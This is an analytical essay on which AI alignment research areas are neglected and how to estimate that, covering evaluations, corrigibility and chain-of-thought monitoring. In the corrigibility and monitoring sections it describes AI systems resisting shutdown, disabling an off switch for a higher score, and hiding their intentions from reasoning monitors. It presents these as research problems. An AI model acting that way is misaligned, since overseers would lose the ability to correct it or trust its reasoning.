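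The usual defense of evaluations is that they can be valuable if people change their plans when the results are bad. Barnes hoped that good tests might delay dangerous models by about a year, at a time when slightly safer models could help with alignment research. That benefit depends on a rule that connects results to decisions. The 2024 compilers thought *safety cases*, structured arguments that a particular deployment is safe, had an advantage because a company that couldn't make a convincing argument would have to stop. A safety framework can provide a similar rule for evaluations, but only if the company sets thresholds in advance and keeps to them.

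The reply justifies having evaluators, but not expanding every kind of evaluation. Another automatic benchmark for tasks that nearly all models can do would probably change no decision. One more person could more plausibly change a decision by finding out whether a model behaves well when it doesn't suspect a test, or by checking a company's evidence from the inside. Barnes had wanted people for slow, difficult investigations of particular models, and those remain hard to staff even though evaluation as a whole no longer lacks people.

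## Corrigibility, written reasoning and other calls made from 2022 on

In 2022, while Barnes was looking for people to test models, Nate Soares of MIRI complained that almost nobody was working on the central problem of alignment. Others have since called smaller areas neglected, with mixed results. Work on overseeing models' written reasoning grew from two named researchers in 2023 to at least ten full-time equivalents in 2025. Research on corrigibility, or AI that accepts correction and shutdown, is still tiny. Research on Soares's problem is also tiny, but researchers disagree about whether that problem is real.

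### Soares and the "sharp left turn"

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicted that at some point an AI will begin to perform well far outside the situations it was trained for, but that its good behaviour will not carry over. He called this moment the "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution. Apes that felt hunger and liked sex passed on more of their genes, so natural selection favoured those drives. Their human descendants eventually became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, but they didn't start to care about it, and they invented condoms.

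The argument depends on a difference between skills and goals. Many different kinds of training task all teach an AI to reason accurately and plan well, because false beliefs cause trouble whatever the task. Soares sees no comparable pressure towards the goals that developers want. An AI whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to fill warehouses with paper both need accurate physics, but learning better physics won't make the second adopt the first one's goal. Both also do better if nobody switches them off, so a more capable system has more reason, and more ability, to get around the limits its developers trained into it.

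He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The AI also learns to answer moral questions correctly, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. It still avoids wishful thinking in the new situations, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

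Soares called this problem "currently neglected" in a second post that year, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He went through about a dozen approaches and asked whether each would help keep a very capable AI directed at any aim its developers chose, even one as simple as making diamonds. He thought most of them assumed the problem away. For example, one plan was to train a second network to report what the first one knows. He objected that the first network might invent new concepts during the turn, and the second would stop understanding it just when people most needed the reports.

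He counted only a few attempts as aimed at the problem. One was the study of natural abstractions, or whether different minds form the same concepts, though he noted that its main proponent was by then mostly working on something else. Another was work by some researchers supported by MIRI. He estimated that three to six people were trying that sort of thing, and expected them to need a century at the pace of the previous decade. He thought the odds might improve with fifty people.

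This is a claim of relative neglect, and Soares's pessimism depended on it unusually heavily. He thought alignment was about as hard as other scientific problems that people have solved, and that people would fail because they weren't trying.

Hardly anyone worked on the problem as Soares meant it. The 2023 review of research agendas lists a small group that set out to characterise the sharp left turn, with about two full-time equivalents and $269,200 in funding. Its members had drifted towards general questions about goal-directed reasoning, and its only output was a post-mortem. All three people named had already left the project. One of them, Vivek Hebbar, had been among the people Soares argued with in his second post.

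Members of an alignment team tried to make the scenario more precise in a two-part post, and Longterm Wiki, a reference site, keeps a copy. A clearer account of the danger may help researchers decide which safety properties are likely to break, but it isn't yet a method for keeping them intact. In 2025 the closest work was still in the theory of agents. Arb Research estimates that 1 to 10 FTEs work on how an agent can modify itself without losing its goals, and 1 to 10 on natural abstractions. Both lines of work were older than Soares's posts, and MIRI had by then parted with its agent foundations team.

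Soares was therefore right that few people worked on the problem, and that is still true. It is harder to say whether more people should have. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, presents the opposing argument that alignment generalises further than capabilities. If training makes an AI robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, that motive can guide it in many situations it has never met, just as an honest accountant doesn't need to relearn honesty in a new job. The review also notes that pessimists question whether the AI was robustly motivated in the first place. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and its own conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

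Recent experience looks better for the optimists. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that more capable models comply better with written specifications of how they should behave. But Soares had already predicted that AIs would improve on such measures before a sharp left turn, and that this would give people a false sense of security. He admitted that his view was inconvenient, since he expected little further warning. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without such a turn. He did not specify the thresholds, so nobody can check whether today's models have passed them.

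### Corrigibility

An AI can sometimes score better by resisting shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 points for finishing a job and none if its operator stops it halfway, which it expects to happen 30% of the time. Its expected score is 7. If it can disable the off switch and loses only one point for doing so, it will score 9, so it disables the switch. Giving it 10 points for being shut down removes that incentive, but also leaves it no reason to keep the switch working. If it gets even slightly more than 10, it will try to get itself shut down.

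The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving the AI incomplete preferences. It would try to do well for however long it runs, but have no preference between a short run and a long one. By disabling the off switch, it would lose a point if the run is long and only make a long run more likely, which it doesn't care about. Researchers would still need a way to train such preferences into a large model and to check that they last.

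The complaint about neglect came from the 2023 review, which pointed readers to an online discussion of corrigibility, called the comments "extremely good" and objected that none of the commenters were working on the subject. It also mentioned a "neglected result" by Holtman, who had told Critch three years earlier that his table left out corrigibility.

| Review | FTEs | Papers and posts listed |
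|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | none |
| 2024 | 1–10 | 3 |
| 2025 | two entries of 1–10 each | 19 |

The 2023 figure covers formal work on whether powerful AIs will seek power, which the compilers treated as the opposite of corrigibility. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* kept that entry, and the 2025 edition added a second for other work on corrigibility.

The growth was smaller than the jump to 19 items suggests. One item, a proposal for the shutdown problem by John Wentworth and David Lorell, had already appeared in the 2024 list. Three more are about cryptography and backdoors (also called trojans), which are a real security problem but not closely related to whether an AI will accept correction. This leaves 15 items, or about 2% of the links in the 2025 review, and not all of them are advances. In 2025, for example, Max Harms published *Serious Flaws in CAST*, a post about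 his own 2024 proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal.

To keep its share of the field, an area with three people in 2023 would have needed four or five in 2025. The estimates are too wide to show whether corrigibility kept its share. Even 20 people, the upper limit of the two entries, would be about 3% of McAleese's total for 2025. Arb Research also sorts agendas by the classic problems they might help with, and lists six for the difficulty of making an AI corrigible, compared with 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values. Nobody has published a count for 2026.

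The compilers were right that few people worked on corrigibility, and the area was still small two years later. The complaint had at most a modest effect. Thornley, whom the 2023 review recommended separately, appears among the area's researchers from 2024 on, but Holtman does not.

Whether corrigibility needs more researchers depends on how corrigible ordinary training can make models. Developers can already stop a model by turning off the servers it runs on, and when some models resisted shutdown in experiments, a clearer instruction ended the resistance. A company could reasonably conclude that it has more urgent problems. In the newer of the two entries, the researchers expect companies to build very capable AI with much the same methods as today, and argue that teaching a model to follow instructions doesn't make it robustly corrigible. If they and Soares are right, companies won't find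 out that they needed this research until a model is able to resist.

### Reading what a model writes before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, describes how an automated monitor can read this reasoning and flag anything suspicious, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The developer can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely.

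In 2023 the field map listed two people working on oversight of this kind, Tamera Lanham and Ansh Radhakrishnan, both at Anthropic. A year later the closest matching entry had one FTE, Daniel Kokotajlo. He wanted one model to do the reasoning and a second to write the answer users see, so that only the second would be under pressure to sound agreeable. A third program would reword each step of the reasoning, scrambling any message hidden in the choice of words. By 2025 the entry for monitoring written reasoning listed 17 papers and posts, an estimated 10 to 100 FTEs, and funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

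The 2023 map listed two people in this area, which would have needed about three in 2025 to keep its share of the field. The map probably missed a few people, since it put a group at Anthropic and New York University that was studying whether models' written reasoning reflects their actual reasoning under another heading. But even the lowest estimate for 2025 is ten, so the area is almost certainly less neglected than it was.

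The cause was a change in the models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length in text, and other companies soon built similar models. Before that, researchers had to ask a model to write out its reasoning, and had little assurance that this reasoning affected its answer. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called the change lucky, because it had been "very far from clear" that general-purpose agents would develop this way. Even a forecaster who knew in 2023 exactly how many people worked in the area would have had to guess what kind of model companies would build next.

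Researchers also changed their minds about how to use the method. The 2023 entry describes training models to reason in English and penalising reasoning that looks dangerous. By 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI were warning that such penalties could teach models to hide their intentions. Suppose a model cheats on 100 programming tasks and writes down its plan in 80 of them. If its developer penalises those 80 plans, the model might stop cheating in these cases, or it might keep cheating just as often without mentioning it, and the monitor would catch nothing. Kokotajlo's design was meant to avoid this problem.

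Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is "not a panacea". The written steps are an incomplete record of what the model computes, and may drift from ordinary language as training continues. One paper on the 2025 list is called *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The best reply comes from Scott Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task is so hard that they have to reason in writing to do it. This might well apply to complicated sabotage, but perhaps not to simple sabotage.

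The Frontier Model Forum, the big developers' industry body, backed the method in January 2026. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommends more research, standards for measuring how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and using the results as a key metric when companies decide how to develop and deploy models. This might keep researchers in the area for some time. But companies train models to reason in text because it makes them more capable. If a company found a better way for models to reason that people couldn't read, it would have to give up some performance to keep its models easy to monitor. If it chose not to, much of the research would be of little use.

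### AE Studio's search for neglected approaches

AE Studio, an American software consultancy with about 150 staff, went further and chose projects mainly by how neglected they were. It had been using its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces, partly in the hope of making people clever enough to solve alignment. In late 2023 it decided that AI was advancing too quickly for that plan and set up an alignment team.

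AE Studio reasoned that researchers had explored only a small part of the space of possible solutions. If the popular approaches were merely the best in that part, a team that tried many unusual ones would be more likely to find something new. AE Studio published ten ideas that it considered neglected and promising, and planned prizes for other people's suggestions. Only six of the ten were research directions, and the others were recruitment, safety start-ups, hiring out its engineers to alignment researchers and lobbying for government money.

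The first idea was to study how the brain produces empathy and other social behaviour, and to build AI that works similarly. AE Studio suggested that others had overlooked it because most alignment researchers came from mathematics and computer science and knew little about cognitive science. It said they may also have confused learning from the brain with assuming that AI will resemble one. 80,000 Hours asks for this kind of explanation, which gives a bad reason for the neglect. AE Studio was right that few people worked on the idea. The reviews list a single researcher, Steven Byrnes, for the closest agenda in both 2023 and 2024, and 1 to 5 FTEs in 2025.

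At least one idea on the list had more support. AE Studio wanted more attention and funding for AI designs that people can prove safe. The 2023 review counted only about five people working on one such design, but estimated its funding at very roughly £50 million.

The team's best-known project, *self-other overlap*, came from the idea about empathy. Researchers give a model pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they concern the model itself or somebody else. Training then reduces |a − b|², the squared distance between the activations a and b that the two prompts produce. To deceive someone, a model has to keep what it knows separate from what the other person believes, and the researchers hope that more overlap makes this harder. One worry is that honest behaviour needs the same separation, since a good teacher, for example, has to keep track of what a pupil doesn't know yet.

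By 2025 the team had written at least two papers or posts on using the method to make language models less deceptive. The team also studied what happens when a network learns to predict its own internal states, surveyed alignment researchers and wrote a paper on when models report subjective experience. The programme's estimated size rose from 1–10 FTEs in 2024 to 15 in 2025, about a tenth of the company's original staff.

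AE Studio hoped that other companies would copy its model of lending engineers to alignment researchers, but there is little sign that any have. The 2025 review's entry on the search for neglected approaches in general lists AE Studio as the only organisation and the only funder. It also lists no critiques, perhaps because few outsiders have looked closely at the results. None of the ten ideas has yet become an area that many other researchers work on, but it is too early to call the programme a failure, since one success in ten could justify a search of this type.

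### Anthropic's list of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic published a list of research directions for people outside the company. Its Alignment Science team had asked members to describe open problems they thought were important. Anthropic, which expected to use the results, was working on some of these problems but said it lacked the capacity to invest in many of the others.

Most items on the list don't claim that an area is neglected. For instance, Anthropic said there was already substantial work on using AI assistants to improve human oversight, and asked for more. A few items do claim that others had done little. Anthropic called the faithfulness of written reasoning "important but underexplored", and said it knew of no work on automatically finding inputs where a strong model understands something that a weaker one does not. The table gives the closest entries in the review that Arb Research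 completed at the end of that year.

| What Anthropic wanted | Closest entry in 2025 | FTEs | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to tell whether written reasoning is faithful | Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 | 17 |
| Studies of how a model's persona affects its behaviour | Character training and persona steering | no estimate | 13 |
| Ways to detect large differences between two models | Model diffing | 10–30 | 9 |
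| Models that can report their own internal states | Introspection training | 2–20 | 3 |

Written reasoning was a poor choice for anyone who wanted an uncrowded area, because it became crowded that same year. Anthropic was probably still right that the area needed more work. The company's models had begun to reason at length in text, and Anthropic had to know how far to trust what they wrote.

Research on personas also grew quickly. Anthropic had asked whether a small change in a model's personality could affect its behaviour in unrelated situations. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example they called *emergent misalignment*. Models they trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour then misbehaved in many other ways, for example by giving harmful advice. Arb Research lists 17 papers and posts on this effect and 10 to 50 FTEs. Some of the papers attribute it to features inside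 the model that correspond to a persona. This surprising experiment probably drew more people to the subject than Anthropic's list did.

The third item is harder to check. Model diffing mostly compares a model before and after fine-tuning to find out what the extra training changed. Anthropic wanted a way to detect when a strong model was acting on knowledge that a weaker one lacked, so that people could inspect those cases. Counting everyone who compares models would suggest that this gap has closed, but none of the nine items appears to address Anthropic's question.

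Introspection is the smallest of the four. Anthropic suggested, for example, training a model to describe its plans in a board game and checking the description against its later moves. Anthropic researchers co-wrote two of the three papers on the 2025 list. Someone who chose introspection would have found far fewer competitors than someone who chose written reasoning, although Anthropic had called only written reasoning "underexplored".

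## Which methods of estimating neglect the record supports

A student who read Anthropic's list in 2025 had to guess which of its areas would still be uncrowded a few years later. People usually make such guesses in one of five ways: counting who works in an area now, asking an expert for a score, extrapolating past growth, asking who will pay for the work, or watching what trainees choose. The table applies each method to three areas, using roughly the information available when researchers first called for help there.

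| Method | Agent foundations | Mechanistic interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount at the time | 10 (2014): neglected | 10 (2021): neglected | 5 (2022): neglected |
| Critch's scores of 2020 | Would stay very neglected | Neglect would fall sharply | Not scored |
| Growth at the field's rate of 28% a year | 151 people in 2025 | 27 people in 2025 | 10 people in 2025 |
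| Who would pay | Almost nobody: stays small | Companies: grows | Companies and governments: grows |
| Trainees' interest | Few openings: stays small | Strong: grows | Few applicants: stays small |
| **Estimate for 2025** | **8** | **about 200** | **100** |

The rows on payment and trainees are reconstructions, and it's easy to reconstruct a good forecast once you know the answer. Three areas are also too few to rank the methods with much confidence.

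### Headcounts and expert scores

The three areas started with nearly the same number of people and ended up very different in size, so a headcount was enough to establish absolute neglect but didn't help identify lasting neglect. Even so, a published headcount might have corrected a mistaken assumption in 2022, when Barnes got few applications because people thought her team already had enough good candidates.

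Critch's scores did better, since he put agent foundations and interpretability in the right order and explained why. But neither his table nor the 2022 list by Woodside and Hendrycks included evaluations. Any list of scores is likely to miss an area so neglected that it has no papers or no name.

The reasons given for neglect scores have held up better than the scores themselves. Woodside and Hendrycks gave honest AI and power-averseness the same three dots, so a student could not have used the scores to predict which area would attract more researchers. Their remark that machine-learning researchers readily see the value of honesty was more useful. Reasons can also be checked against later events, which is hard to do with scores.

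### Extrapolating growth

McAleese's 2022 model forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The count that year was 620, so the forecast was 22% too low. Much of the error came from the starting point. The curve McAleese fitted to past years gave only about 230 people for 2022, when the count was about 300. Applying the forecast's growth rate of 28% a year to 300 gives 629 for 2025, within 2% of the actual count.

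That match may make the method look more accurate than it is. McAleese found more organisations for the 2025 edition, including some that had existed for years, and a reader noticed that the estimates for past years had all gone up. The estimate for 2016 rose from fewer than 50 people to more than 100. Part of the increase arises because the newer model uses each organisation's present size for every year it has existed. But the reader suggested that if McAleese is still discovering old organisations, the true total could be 50% higher than the count, or even double it.

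Even a perfect forecast of the total, made in 2022, would have been little help in choosing an area, because organisations founded later largely determined which areas gained share. In the 2025 dataset, 243 of the 620 FTEs work at organisations that McAleese dates to 2023 or later. Of those 243, 100 are in evaluations, 65 in interpretability and one in agent foundations.

Projecting an area's past growth forward isn't much more reliable. Mechanistic interpretability grew from about 10 people in 2021 to about 80 in 2023. At that rate it would have had 640 people by 2025, three times the actual number. The method works well for agent foundations, because that area hardly grew either before or after the projection.

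### Asking who will pay

Asking who will pay for the work has the best record of the five methods. Soares and Fallenstein in effect asked this in 2014, when they argued that companies could build very capable AI without a theory of agents and so had no reason to fund one. Critch asked it about interpretability. The question also helps distinguish honest AI, which users want, from power-averseness, which hardly anyone would pay for.

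Estimating neglect by asking who would pay for the work fails when the forecaster overlooks a possible payer. Someone in 2022 who considered only customers would have expected evaluations to remain a small field, because testing whether a model can copy itself doesn't make it sell better.

One way to avoid this mistake is to ask what decision-makers can understand. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* sorts problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can grasp them. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while a problem they understand looks unsolved, so anyone who wants the release has a reason to fund a solution. It is much easier to brief a minister on whether a model could help make a weapon than on how an agent should reason about exact copies of itself. This test therefore predicts growth in evaluations but not in agent foundations, which is what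 happened.

The same essay argues that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk, because it brings very powerful AI closer. If so, the areas that nobody will pay for are the ones that most need people, and a student could treat a lack of funding as a reason to enter an area. The argument assumes that leaders will go ahead with very powerful AI as soon as the problems they understand look solved, and that the obscure problems are real. Many alignment researchers would dispute that the problems studied in agent foundations are real.

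How long neglect lasts may also depend on its cause. *Neglectedness is not enough* argues that neglect due to poor reasoning is less stable than neglect due to a lack of empathy. It gives climate change and AI as examples of threats that society spends more on as they become more real and easier to see. Work on evaluations fits this pattern well. The neglect of agent foundations fits neither category, because the people who declined to work on it mostly shared MIRI's fears and knew its arguments. Their disagreement with MIRI has lasted more than a decade.

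### Watching what trainees choose

Trainees choose topics before any headcount includes them, so their choices should give an early signal. They did for interpretability, where Conjecture noticed a surge of independent researchers in November 2022, before any of the annual reviews had counted the area. But the signal was wrong for evaluations, as Barnes had few applicants shortly before governments began hiring testers in large numbers. A proper test would compare the topics applicants choose each year with headcounts some years later.

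A large number of applicants can also hide a shortage of senior researchers. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented beginners and too few senior people to supervise them. Even when there is money to hire more juniors, each senior researcher can take on only so many before quality drops. Organisations therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision, and rely on recommendations from colleagues they trust. A beginner may think such an area is full even though the people running teams in it find it badly understaffed.

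### When the newcomer needs three years of training

All these methods matter most to people who can't start straight away. Suppose ten people work in an area today and a newcomer needs three years of training. If the area grows by 21% a year, it will have about 18 people by the time the newcomer arrives (10 × 1.21³), and under the 1/N rule the newcomer's marginal value will be about 56% of what they expected. If it grows by 60% a year, it will have about 41 people (10 × 1.6³), and the newcomer's marginal value will be about a quarter of what they expected.

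Assuming 60% growth isn't extreme. About ten people worked on mechanistic interpretability in August 2021, and someone who started training for it then would have found more than 100 people working on it in 2024.

The choice between areas should take into account how fast each one is growing compared with the others. If every area grows by 21% a year, they all become more crowded but their order doesn't change. If an area of 10 people grows by 60% a year and one of 20 grows by 21%, the smaller area looks twice as neglected today, but in three years it will have 41 people and the other will have 35.

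A good reply is that early work can shape everything that comes later. The 1/N rule ignores this because it treats each person's contribution as independent of the people who follow. Olah gave his area a name, a journal and a style of research, and Barnes's team helped design the kind of policy that many AI companies now have. People who enter early can also become supervisors, whom MATS Research found to be scarce. An early researcher who trains ten others may do far more good than the size of the area suggests.

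I expect this to matter a lot for someone who is ready now, and much less for a student who will be the forty-first person to arrive. The obvious response is to train for less time, as MATS trainees do. At 60% growth, a newcomer who needs only six months would find about 13 people there. But early influence can also do harm, as when a few promising results drew so many groups into sparse autoencoders.

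### The cobweb in engineering

Economists have studied a similar timing problem among engineers. Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) analysed the American market from 1948 to 1972. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains the model using the example of NASA, whose founding in 1958 suddenly raised demand for engineers. Universities need about four years to train more, so in the meantime wages rise and employers complain of a shortage. The high wages attract more students than employers will want to hire at those wages. When those students graduate, wages fall, people talk of a glut and enrolment drops, which leads to the next shortage. The model is named for the cobweb shape this cycle makes on a graph of wages against employment.

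In a later thesis, Syverson extended Freeman's model to 1986 and found that it accurately followed the trends in engineering enrolment. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* explains that the cycle only arises if students judge a career mainly by its current pay. The economics textbook it draws on concludes that students do systematically misjudge their future earnings.

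Ryoo and Rosen (2004) found in *The Engineering Labor Market* that a model in which students partly forecast future demand also fits the data reasonably well. They concluded that subsidies to train people ahead of demand are misplaced unless policymakers know more about the future market than the people in it do.

A student who picks an area because few people work there today is making the same kind of bet as one who picks engineering because it pays well today. But wages fall when there are too many engineers, which the next group of students can take as a warning, whereas a post calling an area neglected stays online unchanged after the area has filled. However, the National Academy of Engineering notes that the market settles faster when people can adjust without long training, and some alignment researchers can change areas within months.

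Interpretability has so far gone through only the first half of such a cycle. It had a shortage of people in 2021, and in 2025 Nanda considered it oversubscribed, but no headcount yet shows people leaving. Ryoo and Rosen's condition is also a useful test for funders. The British government could sensibly pay for evaluators ahead of demand because it was creating the demand itself, while a charity that trains people for an area with no employers is taking a bigger risk.

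### Calls that undo themselves

If a judgment that an area is neglected persuades enough people to work on it, the area stops being neglected. The judgment is then out of date, but that doesn't mean it was wrong when it was made. Growth would falsify only a prediction that the area would stay small. MIRI's 2014 judgment about agent foundations is still accurate partly because so few people responded to it.

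Calls for people to work on a neglected area can recruit too many, though. Suppose an area with N people has a value of k log N, and it now has ten people. An eleventh would add 0.095k. If forty readers each decide to become the eleventh, the area grows to 50 people, and the forty together add k log(50/10), or about 1.61k. That averages 0.040k each, less than half of what they expected. The area is still better off, but some of the forty would probably have done more good elsewhere.

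People who make these appeals could reduce the problem by saying how many people they want. Barnes asked for three to ten contractors, and Soares thought the odds might improve with fifty people working on his problem. Most of the other appeals give no number, so a reader in 2026 can't tell whether one from 2021 has been answered.

There is little evidence that judgments about neglect lead people to work on an area. The clearest case is AE Studio, which says it chose its projects by how neglected they were and had about 15 full-time-equivalent staff on them by 2025. Such judgments can also direct money, as when the Alignment Project put over £15 million into areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Outside AI, in *A cause can be too neglected*, an animal welfare researcher recalls finding that seemingly nobody worked on the suffering of fish used as bait and taking this as an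 advantage.

Training programmes may spread the effect of calling an area neglected. MATS Research found that fellowships are crucial hiring pipelines, so the topics its mentors offer probably affect which areas grow. But its interviews were about hiring, and don't show that trainees picked a topic because someone had called it neglected.

Other cases count against a strong effect from calling a topic neglected. Barnes struggled to find applicants, and work on corrigibility grew only slightly after the 2023 complaint that nobody worked on it. Work on written reasoning grew quickly after OpenAI released o1, and work on personas after the surprising results on emergent misalignment. I think new models, new money and good teaching materials have drawn many more people to topics than statements about neglect have. Funders could test this by publishing how many proposals they receive on each topic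 before and after they ask for more.

### Two older warnings

Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, pointed out that people who call a cause neglected may mean that more resources would lead to more promising projects, that they care about the cause much more than the rest of society does, or that few people and little money are devoted to it. Only the first is close to what a newcomer wants to know. Oesterheld regards the other two as proxies that people use because they are easier to measure. To estimate marginal value from a headcount, one needs to know how quickly returns diminish, and the curve's scale and shape can differ between areas.

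The same headcount and growth can mean a crowded area or a nearly empty one, depending on the area's scale. Suppose an area's value is k log(1 + N/s), where N is the number of people working in it and s is roughly the number at which crowding begins to matter. One more person then adds about k/(s + N). If s is 1, growth from 10 people to 20 cuts the value of the next person by 48%. If s is 100, the same growth cuts it by only 8%.

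Evaluations seem to have a large s. Every major new model needs testing, and existing tests become less useful as models improve, so a hundred people can all do different work. Sparse autoencoders probably had a small s, because many groups were making small improvements to the same tool.

How returns change as an area grows also matters. *A cause can be too neglected* points out that the first people in an area have no earlier knowledge to build on, no mentors, and funders who have never heard of the problem and must be persuaded to care about it. Olah's experience fits this description, since he spent much of his first three years on dead ends. In the discussion below the essay, a reader proposed measuring neglect for an investment of a given size instead of for one extra person. That would explain why the British government could do so much in evaluations. It could pay for a team of 50,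 a computing budget and access to the companies, while a single student who entered at the same time would have had to find all of these.

Oesterheld also warns against counting the same factor twice, which could easily happen with Critch's scores. Critch defined neglect as progress relative to need, so a high neglect score already reflects how much the work matters. Multiplying his neglect and helpfulness scores would count importance twice and overrate areas such as accountability that scored high on both.

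Christiano's *Neglectedness and impact* (80,000 Hours, 2014) concerns the second of those meanings, caring more than others do. Suppose you value preventing animal suffering ten times as much as society does, but otherwise share its values. Society spends on each good until another pound would buy about the same value, by society's standards, wherever it was spent. A pound spent on animals then buys about as much as any other pound by society's standards, and about ten times as much by yours. In general, if you care K times as much about something, you should expect about K times the return from spending on it.

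Christiano's argument explains why alignment as a whole could be a good place to work, since the rest of the world has spent so little on it. It gives much less reason to prefer one area of alignment to another. K is larger when the other possible investors have different aims, but the people who turned down agent foundations wanted to prevent the same disasters as MIRI, so K was close to 1. They disagreed about what would work, and the argument doesn't favor an area for that reason. Aims do differ in the case of power-averseness. A company loses money if its AI declines to gain influence, so the shortage of work in this area is less likely to reflect a careful judgment that the work is useless.

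Christiano adds in his notes that the comparison should be with the marginal investor, meaning whoever cares least about a cause but still finds it worth funding. In evaluations, that investor changed within about a year from a small nonprofit to a national government. He also limits the argument to opportunities that society is almost willing to take. An opportunity that nobody seriously considers may be excellent or worthless, and the argument can't be used to determine which.

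Christiano also recognized the timing problem. People invest in skills they will use years later, so in principle they should evaluate the opportunities that will exist then. He thought this might be much harder than asking who cares about the outcome, and judging by these three areas, he was right.

### Counting researchers when AI does the research

All of these methods assume that people do the research, which is increasingly untrue. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Claude took on a growing share of the research work during 2025.

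Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Training methods were scored by the share of the performance gap between the two models that they recovered. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23%. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

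Eight hundred hours is about five months of full-time work for one person. At the same price, $1 million would buy about 22 years of full-time work. A funder could therefore give an area of three people far more labour than it has ever had without changing its headcount. An hour of an agent's time isn't worth the same as an hour of a researcher's, and nobody has a good way to convert one into the other.

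Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* has since extended the result to ten kinds of bad behaviour. Claude worked on each one separately and substantially reduced them all. On deception, its best method did 20% better than the best proposal from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison is unfair to the humans because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. However, Claude's methods also worked on larger models than the ones it had developed them on.

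AI seems to help most in areas where results are easy to check, so it may change how areas rank by neglect. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that people have a good record of judging ordinary experimental science, and that much alignment research is work of this kind. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because often people can check it only by thinking about it.

AI has already helped a lot with interpretability and evaluations. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret other models before late 2025, and that Anthropic has built agents that design evaluations, though the agents have many limitations. The picture is more mixed for agent foundations, because a computer can check a proof about ideal agents but someone still has to decide whether the definition of an agent is right.

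This could make people more valuable in an area even as the total work there grows. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. In March 2026, he expected that AI would not replace human judgment on this within 18 months, and he wanted funders to stop paying for people who mainly run experiments. Forecasts of what AI can't do have often proved wrong, so his 18-month forecast deserves some doubt. But if he is right about the current bottleneck, an area with a hundred people running experiments and two choosing the questions is neglected, and a headcount would not show it.

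Similarly, the employers that MATS Research interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years. When a reader asked how well the predictions in the 2024 edition of the report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked, but its impression was that the broad types of researcher still made sense.

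Future field maps will need to record more than names. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that safety research increasingly happens inside AI companies and well-funded nonprofits instead of universities. A company's staff page doesn't show outsiders how many AI agents each employee is running. Paper counts will be no better, since one person with enough computing power may soon publish as much as a whole group did in 2022. Maps would be more useful if they recorded how much computing power each area uses and how many people in it can tell whether the results are right.
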